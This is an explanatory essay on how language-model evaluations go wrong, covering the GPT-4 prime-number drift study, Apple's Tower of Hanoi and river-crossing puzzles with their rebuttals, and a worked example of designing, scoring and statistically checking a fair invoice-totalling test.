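GPT-4's two scores are close to the two extremes in the middle column, so Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same four model versions on 500 composite numbers. Like the original numbers, these were between 1,000 and 20,000. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so a model couldn't tell that it was composite from the last digit alone. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 switched the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and were guessing.

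The March version's written reasoning looked more convincing than it was. For 19997, it listed 33 possible divisors and stated that none worked, without showing a single division. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the difference between checking and pretending to check is unclear, since a model could in principle do a division without writing down the remainder. But the March version called nearly all the composites prime, which it would not have done if it had checked the divisors.

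### What the revised figures show

Chen and colleagues accepted the criticism. On 1 August 2023, according to a comment thread at Normal Tech, they released a version of the study that included composites. On a balanced set of 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. That fall is much smaller than in the original study but still large, and the 84% is hard to reconcile with the view that all four versions were equally bad.

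The choice of composites can account for much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Take a rule that calls those numbers composite and everything else prime. It gets every prime right and 67% of the composites, so on a balanced set it scores

(100% + 67%) / 2 ≈ 84%

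The match with GPT-4's March score may be a coincidence, so it doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this rule. But a model could score 84% without being able to tell whether a number such as 1,147 (31 × 37) is prime. The rule would not have worked on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites.

The study's main conclusion was correct. Chen and colleagues wrote that the "same" service can behave very differently after a few months, and they advised companies to keep monitoring it. GPT-4's average reply to the prime questions shrank from 821 characters to 4 because the June version did not reason as requested and answered only "No". GPT-3.5 had a different fault in March, when it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the conclusion that the number was prime. The grading counted the "No".

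Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability. But they say this is little comfort to a developer whose product has stopped working because the model now responds differently to the same prompt.

The coding part of the study had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The commenters at Normal Tech report that in the revised study, which removed the marks, 70% of the June version's programs worked, up from 50% for the earlier version. The June version was therefore much worse for software that ran its replies directly, but better for a person copying out the code.

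The prime test measured which answer each version leaned towards, but the claim was that GPT-4 had gone from very good to very poor at identifying primes. The test lacked construct validity, meaning that it did not measure the ability it was said to measure. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list construct validity among three hard problems in evaluating language models.

### Apple's puzzles

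*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) attracted even more attention. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size can be increased one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. Only one disk may move at a time, and a disk may never lie on a smaller one.

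The number of moves follows from the way the puzzle is solved. To move n disks, the player first moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then puts the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1 in general. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work, but the program stays the same:

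```python
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

Shojaee and colleagues asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing out every move without tools, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt. They ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and soon scored zero as more were added.

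The paper also found that near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Performance didn't improve even when the prompt included the algorithm and a model only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued that if language models can't solve a puzzle that a program solved in 1957, their chances of reaching artificial general intelligence "seem truly remote".

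### What the critics got right

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One of its objections concerned the length of the answers. In its corrected version, Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move, which gives these lengths for the final list of moves alone:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
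| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million |

The original tests went up to 20 disks, according to Goedecke. A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the solution for 13 disks or more, however well it understands the puzzle, so a score of zero at those sizes doesn't measure its reasoning.

The river-crossing puzzle had a worse fault, because its larger versions were impossible. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, up to five pairs can cross, but six or more cannot. Shojaee and colleagues kept the boat at three and went on adding pairs, so every model was bound to fail the larger puzzles. Lawsen complains that models got zero for correctly recognising that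 a puzzle was impossible, but gives no example of a model doing so.

A third puzzle, about stacking blocks, asked for the shortest solution, but the grading program accepted any valid one. Finding a valid solution is fairly easy and finding the shortest is very hard, so a model that followed the instructions may have attempted a harder task than the grading required.

Lawsen also changed what the models had to produce, asking for a program in the language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, in under 5,000 tokens, but gives no counts and says there were too few trials for firm statistics. The result is still easy to believe because the program is a standard textbook exercise, but that also means the models could have memorised it, so the result shows only that they knew a solution.

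### The defence, and the errors in the first rebuttal

Lawsen's reply had its own mistakes. The first version assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. That would have used up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks and explained the collapse, but readers pointed out that models don't repeat the list. The reply also stated 5 tokens per move when its formulas used 10.

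Lawsen meant the reply as a joke, and Claude Opus wrote most of it. Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces a post in which Lawsen explains that the "obvious satire" had looked genuine because, according to a researcher in the field, conference submissions of about this quality were common. Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) reports that by 21 June there was a response to Lawsen's reply, titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*.

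Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Lawsen's paper "an error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. His criticism is fair when applied to the token calculation, but the paper is right that the river crossings with six or more pairs have no solution.

The stronger reply to the length objection, made by Marcus in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, is that models failed with eight disks, even though the 255 moves required fit easily within the limit. Lawsen's corrected version concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early, quoting one model's output about stopping "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but it can't explain most of them, because Shojaee and colleagues found that the models typically made an illegal move at about move 40 of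 the 255 for eight disks and within the first 100 or so moves for ten.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They note that most models already failed the three-pair crossing, which is solvable in 11 moves. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks.

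They and Marcus both compare testing models without tools to setting a mathematics exam. A teacher who sets an integral already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method, so the student can't complain that software would have solved it. The analogy holds only in part, because a student who explained the method correctly but slipped at line 40 of a 255-line calculation would get most of the marks, while Apple's grading gave none.

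### Replications on puzzles that can be solved

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, fixed the faults in the two most disputed puzzles and repeated them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position each time, so no reply had to be long. Gemini still started to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together in dialogue struggled from four disks on, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also addressed the objection that the answers were too long. It tested only the Tower of Hanoi and allowed 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off. It concluded that token limits were not the main constraint.

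On river crossings, by contrast, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but the method is simple. Two pairs go over, one pair comes back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Everyone always travels with their own agent, so nobody can break the rule. Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, though Apple had reported that most of the models it tested failed this puzzle. Gemini struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where two pairs don't fit and few sequences work.

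Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran only ten attempts per puzzle on one model, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance. Length alone doesn't make a puzzle hard for a model. The river-crossing scores reflected Apple's choice of boat and models more than the abilities of reasoning models in general.

### Why a gradual decline looks like a collapse

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't require reasoning to break down at any particular size. They suppose that a network's internal values are always slightly off, that these errors build up over a long repetitive task, and that a wrong token appears when the total passes a threshold. From this they derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects the noise per token, and q, which is roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right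 one. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If c is the number of moves and r is 1/22,500 (an invented value), the formula gives:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 75% |
| 8 | 255 | 29% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2% |

This imaginary model works the same way however many disks there are, but the number of moves doubles with each added disk, so errors accumulate quickly. Plotting these scores against the number of disks would make it look as if the model masters six disks and fails by nine because something in how it works has changed.

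Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi and addition, with two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted the results well in most cases and failed completely in one. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many things, so the good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism they propose. The formula also doesn't explain Apple's most interesting finding, that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder.

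If small slips are the problem, catching them should help, and it does. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system used a separate model call for each move, discarded replies that showed signs of trouble, and repeated each step until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

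Some arithmetic shows why voting is so powerful. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. Without voting, it would finish eight disks in about 8% of attempts and would have practically no chance with 20. If an answer must lead by four votes to win, the wrong one wins with a probability of about

(0.01 / 0.99)⁴ ≈ 1 in 100 million

so the system would finish all 1,048,575 moves about 99% of the time. This assumes that the votes are independent.

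### Results from 2026

The votes are not always independent. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2, without tools and with the winning strategy in the prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and evenly spread. With up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no single move wrong more than 8% of the time, so voting works well on this puzzle.

The other puzzle was Checkers Jumping, also from Apple's set, in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Most moves were easy, but each model had a few that it got wrong again and again, and these differed from model to model. If a model is wrong more than half the time at one position, more votes only make the wrong answer more certain to win. With 13 pieces on each side, or 195 moves, GPT-5.2 gave these results:

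| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One move per call | 0% |
| One move per call, with voting | 20% |
| Looking eight moves ahead when votes disagree | 100% |

Looking ahead helps because a wrong move can lead to a position that makes no sense a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct the move.

GPT-5.2, the newest model in these studies, and o4-mini both ran at a low reasoning setting. Newer models at higher settings can probably write out longer solutions, so eight disks shouldn't be taken as the limit today. The type of failure is still informative, because GPT-5.2 had been told the strategy and could solve the whole puzzle with a little help, but failed every time without that help.

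Apple's test measured whether a model could write out a long procedure without a single mistake. Shojaee and colleagues claimed that it revealed a limit on reasoning. Their own experiment counts against this, because giving the models the algorithm didn't help, as it should have if the difficulty was finding the method. The proofs of 2026 count against the broader claim that such models can't solve hard new problems by reasoning. Marcus's narrower conclusion, that language models "can't be trusted to run algorithms" as the tasks grow, has held up much better. It is also more useful to someone who wants a model to reconcile 255 transactions by hand.

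## How should a fair test be built?

A fair test of a language model starts from a precise claim, because the same questions can be good evidence for one claim and worthless for another. For example, a business might want to know whether it can trust an AI assistant to total its invoices. A short program can do the arithmetic exactly, so wrong totals are easy to identify, but designing the test is harder.

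### State the claim

"Can this assistant be trusted to total an invoice?" is too vague to test. A testable version would be:

> Given the text of an invoice in pounds with 1 to 20 lines and one tax rate, the assistant returns the total, correct to the penny, at least 99% of the time.

This specifies which invoices count, what a right answer is, and how many errors the business will accept. It leaves out photographs, discounts and foreign currencies, so a good result would not be evidence of accuracy on those. Whether 99% accuracy is enough depends on the business. A firm with 20,000 invoices a year would get 200 wrong totals.

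A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores support the claim someone wants to make. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Reviewers who independently read the same papers agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

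Bean and colleagues recommend separating the skill a test is meant to measure from other skills it happens to require. In their example, GSM8K, the set of school word problems, is meant to measure reasoning, but a model can reason correctly and still lose the point through an arithmetic error. They suggest that the model could give its answer as an expression, such as 7 × 2.49 + 3 × 4.11, and let the scoring program calculate the result. That would suit a claim that the assistant can read an invoice, but not the claim above, because the business needs the total.

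Good writing is also poor evidence for the claim. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) warn against assuming that being good at language means being good at thinking, or that being bad at thinking means being bad at language. Even in people, one ability can survive without the other, since some who have lost nearly all their language to a stroke can still do arithmetic. Similarly, an assistant can write a good covering email for an invoice but get the total wrong.

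### Choose the model or the product

The claim is about an assistant, so the business should test the product its staff will use, with the same account type and settings. Testing the model alone can't replace this, as the confusion over the "seventeen" video showed.

Each invoice should go into a new chat. Otherwise an earlier answer can influence a later one, and an early mistake may repeat itself.

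Testing the model directly is still useful, because it can show why the product fails.

### Having an ability and showing it

A model can fail at something it is able to do. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they may drop things only because they can't yet control their hands.

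Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three things that can hide a language model's ability:

- The task makes an extra demand, such as an awkward answer format, that has nothing to do with the ability.
- The model has too little room to compute, like a student who can't do a sum mentally but can do it on paper.
- Another process inside the network interferes, for example when memorised answers override a general method for addition.

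Counting is one of their examples of an extra demand. Researchers gave models letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (the answer is MNQ). Models did well with the normal alphabet but worse with a shuffled one, and some researchers concluded that the models couldn't really reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a Python interpreter. Counting errors can obscure how well a model reasons by analogy, but a test of counting should detect them.

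Extra demands matter most for small models. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 freely available models on four kinds of task, each in a more and a less demanding form. In one task, the more demanding form required a model to write out the missing digits in a pattern, while the other only required it to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. The gap between the two forms was larger for smaller models in three of the four tasks. These were older models not trained to follow instructions, so extra demands probably affect current assistants less. But a business that chooses a small model to save money should be wary of complicated answer formats.

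Hu and Frank also distinguish extra demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, while turning a sum into a word problem or a picture adds a demand. Whether that demand belongs in the test depends on what the test is meant to show. If staff will be uploading photographs of invoices, for example, the test should include reading photographs.

This reasoning can go too far, because someone can always blame a failure on an obstacle. A fair test should therefore remove the obstacle and try again. Firestone gives the example of Nim, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught sign language because chimpanzees may be unable to speak only because of the shape of their vocal tracts. Nim learned some words but not the grammar, which made it much more likely that the ability itself was missing. Similarly, if an assistant still gets totals wrong when it can write out every step, lack of space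 for working is no longer a good explanation.

An ability that stays hidden is also of no use to the business, since staff will depend on what the product actually does.

### Set the conditions

The tester can separate these questions by running the same invoices under four conditions. The last column gives the matching condition for a person, for claims that involve people.

| Condition | What it involves | What the result is evidence about | Matching condition for a person |
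|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The model gives the total immediately, without tools | What the network can compute before it writes anything | Mental arithmetic |
| Written reasoning | The model can write out steps but has no tools | What the model can do unaided | Pen and paper |
| Code available | The model can write and run a program | How well the model uses a tool | A spreadsheet |
| Product as shipped | Staff's usual account, settings and wording | Whether staff can rely on the assistant | An ordinary working day |

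The tester should use the same version of the model in the first three rows, so that a difference in scores has a clear cause. In the answer-only condition, the tester should turn reasoning off, or set it as low as the software allows, and report the setting. Telling the model to reply with just the total is not enough, because many models reason in text that the user never sees.

Suppose the scores are 62%, 94%, 99.5% and 97%, in the order of the table. Writing out the steps removes most of the errors, and running code removes most of the rest. The product scores lower than the model with code, perhaps because it sometimes answers without running code. The tester can check this if the product displays its tool calls. Whatever the reason, the product got 97% right, so the test doesn't support the claim of 99%, although the model with code might have met it. The developer may be able to fix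 this by making the product run code for every invoice.

Nobody should quote the 62% as the assistant's reliability, since staff would never use it that way.

### Compare with people on equal terms

The claim about invoices can be tested without a human comparison, because a program supplies the right answers. A test of whether the assistant is more accurate than a bookkeeper has to compare the two under equal conditions, because unequal conditions can reverse the result.

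A fair test should give a model the same instructions and examples as the people it is compared with. If a bookkeeper sees two worked invoices and a rule for rounding, the model should see them too. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison that didn't do this. People were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in long sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as the people or better.

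Firestone argues that a fair comparison sometimes requires giving humans and machines different versions of a task, just as psychologists reward children with stickers and adults with money. For example, a bookkeeper could read a printed invoice while the model receives the same invoice as text, provided the test isn't meant to measure the ability to read print.

People also get tired and models don't, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out. A bookkeeper who had to total 300 invoices in one sitting would probably make more mistakes towards the end. A fairer test would spread the invoices over several days or among several people.

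If a test compares a model with people, the report should describe the people as carefully as the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and what resources they could use. These details matter here too, because three trained bookkeepers with spreadsheets would set a very different standard from fifty volunteers with pencils.

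### Write and check the questions

One of the test invoices might be this one, with 20% tax to add:

| Item | Quantity | Price each |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks | 7 | £2.49 |
| Folders | 3 | £4.11 |
| Pens | 12 | £4.35 |

A short program finds the total:

```python
lines = [(7, 249), (3, 411), (12, 435)]   # quantity, price in pence
net = sum(q * p for q, p in lines)        # 8196
tax = (net * 20 + 50) // 100              # 1639, to the nearest penny
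total = net + tax                         # 9835, or £98.35
```

But £98.36 is also a reasonable answer. If the business rounds the tax on each line separately, the three amounts are £3.49, £2.47 and £10.44. They add up to £16.40 instead of £16.39, which adds a penny to the £98.35 total. The test must state which rounding rule applies, or it will count a sensible answer as an error. The ambiguity check described earlier, in which competent readers answer without seeing the model's reply, would probably catch this.

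The program also needs checking. It works in whole pence because Python stores most decimals only approximately. For example, `round(2.675, 2)` gives 2.67, not 2.68, because the stored number is slightly below 2.675. A tester who used ordinary decimals could mark a correct total as wrong.

The test invoices should resemble the invoices the claim is about. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of benchmarks took all their questions from readily available datasets, and another 27% took some of them from such datasets. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without a calculator. Its questions therefore use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score does not predict how a model will do on larger ones. Textbook invoices could have the same fault, with prices like £5.00 and £10.00.

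A program can generate random invoices, with equal numbers of short, medium and long ones so that long ones are tested too. Random invoices may still lack the oddities of real ones, such as a refund or a line with no price, so the business should add some of its own past invoices, with private details removed, and report those results separately.

Generated invoices are also new, so a model can't have memorised their totals. If the business wants to repeat the test later, it should generate a new set or keep the old one private, because published questions often end up in training data.

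Wording can also affect the result, so the test should include several phrasings:

- "What is the total including tax?"
- "How much does the customer owe?"
- "Add this up and give me the amount due."

All three phrasings ask for the same number. Bean and colleagues recommend repeating a question in different words when testing language models, which exams for people rarely do, because small changes in a prompt can change the answer. An assistant that gets only one of the phrasings right isn't reliable enough for staff who will word the question however it occurs to them.

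Staff might also ask whether the total printed on an invoice is correct. This is a yes-or-no question, so the test needs a balance of right and wrong totals. If 98% of the printed totals are right, an assistant that always answers "yes" scores 98% and catches no errors. If half were wrong, it would score 50%. The prime-number test of GPT-4 had an extreme version of this fault, since every number in it was prime. The tester should also report accuracy separately for right and wrong totals. The wrong totals should be plausible, such as those produced by leaving out a line or dropping a carry.

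### Score the answers

The scoring program has to find the total in the assistant's reply, and this is easy to get wrong. A reply might read "The total is £98.35, made up of £81.96 plus £16.39 tax". A program that takes the last number would pick out £16.39 and mark a correct reply wrong. One that looks for the right answer anywhere in the reply would accept "£98.35, or rather £98.53", even though the assistant changed its answer to a wrong total.

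A common solution is to ask for a last line in a fixed format, such as "Total: £98.35". This adds a small extra demand, and a model may total the invoice correctly but get the format wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model try again when this happens, so that a formatting failure isn't mistaken for a wrong total. To test the product as shipped, the tester should leave the wording natural and have a person read the replies, as staff would.

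Whatever the method, someone should read every reply that the scoring program marks wrong and a sample of those it marks right. About 81% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues scored at least some answers by exact match, which accepts only answers identical to one on a list. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a valid answer may fail to match simply because the list leaves it out. For invoices, "98.35 GBP" and "£98.35" should both count. A faulty scoring program lowered GPT-5's score on mathematics questions in French by ten percentage points.

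### Score "I don't know"

An assistant that can't total an invoice should say so rather than guess, but most tests don't reward this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing partly because the tests that developers care about give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

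In one test, researchers asked models how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" and told them to give the number only if they knew it. The answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 said two or three in each of ten separate attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's assistant did about as badly, with some answers as high as six or seven. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, reliably counted the letters. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to answer only if it knew evidently did little to stop it from guessing.

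Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is more than zero when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t. Subtracting the common part, −pt, from both sides leaves p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold.

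| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 1 point |
| 0.75 | 3 points |
| 0.9 | 9 points |
| 0.99 | 99 points |

The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary for a general benchmark, but a business can base it on its own costs. If a right total saves £1 of a bookkeeper's time and a wrong one costs £9 to sort out, a right answer should earn 1 point and a wrong one should lose 9, which makes the threshold 0.9.

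The choice can change which assistant looks better. Suppose two assistants are each given 100 invoices. The bolder one answers every time and gets 92 right and 8 wrong. The more cautious one gets 85 right and 1 wrong, and declines to answer 14 times.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Bolder assistant | More cautious assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 92 | 85 |
| 1 point | 84 | 84 |
| 9 points | 20 | 76 |

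Under ordinary scoring the bolder assistant wins, but it would cost this business far more.

Current models don't adjust their answers well enough to scoring rules that penalize wrong answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. But when the penalty was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

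Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard that had a model answer twice and decline to answer if the answers differed. It reduced errors but also lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring, which gives developers a reason not to use it. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard improved the score at every threshold. The questions were about obscure facts, so the negative scores don't predict how these models would do on invoices. The safeguard could work for totals too, though it would miss any mistake the model makes both times.

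A test of the product as shipped should leave the scoring rule out of the prompt, because staff won't include one in their questions. The tester can still deduct points under that rule afterwards. If the assistant can run code, "I don't know" is a disappointing answer to a question that a program could settle, so the report should give the number of such answers as well as the score.

### Repeat the test

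One reply to one invoice shows very little. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a single test, passed or failed, doesn't establish whether a model has a capacity. The test needs many different invoices, and it should give the assistant some of them several times.

These two kinds of repetition reveal different things. An assistant with a 10% error rate might get the same tenth of invoices wrong every time, or it might have a 10% chance of error each time it reads any invoice. Asking again would expose most errors in the second case but none in the first.

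Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the assistant's true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this equal to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So −n × p ≈ −3, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

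When a test finds no errors, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the true error rate could still be. After 300 correct invoice totals, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. An assistant that gets one invoice in a hundred wrong would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300.

| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
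| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The rule requires independent trials. A hundred invoices in three phrasings each are not 300 independent trials, because an invoice that is hard in one phrasing is probably hard in the others. Counting them as 100 trials is safer and raises the bound to about 3%. To keep 300, the tester can use 300 different invoices and pick one of the phrasings at random for each. The tester can then run a smaller set, perhaps 50 invoices, through every phrasing several times to measure how much the answers vary.

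Errors raise the bound to about 4.7/n after one error and 6.3/n after two. An assistant that gets 298 of 300 invoices right scores 99.3%, but its true error rate could still be as high as 2.1%, so the result doesn't support a claim of 99% accuracy.

Requiring a perfect score on 300 invoices can also fail a good assistant. One with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the claim allows, would fail about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 invoices, the business can allow up to four errors and still support the claim of 99% accuracy, and that same assistant would pass more than 99% of the time. The tester should set the number of invoices and the pass mark before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to stop as soon as the score looks right.

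Calculations like these are rare in published work. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Report the result

The report should give enough detail for a reader to repeat the test. It should name the product, the model if the developer discloses it, the date and the settings. It should include the exact prompts, the program that generated the invoices and the scoring rules. For each of the four conditions, it should give the number of right totals, wrong totals, refusals and replies in the wrong format.

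A fair test should also describe the errors. Bean and colleagues recommend checking whether failures come from the skill the test is meant to measure or from something else. If most wrong invoice totals are off by a penny, the rounding rule may have been unclear. If the totals leave out a line, the assistant misread the invoice, and a better calculator won't fix that.

The conclusion should go no further than the claim being tested. In the example above, it might read: "In December 2026, on default settings, the assistant correctly totalled 298 of 300 generated invoices with 1 to 20 lines and one tax rate. This does not establish 99% accuracy." The date matters because products change, as GPT-4 did in 2023. The business should therefore repeat a smaller version of the test regularly, with new invoices each time.
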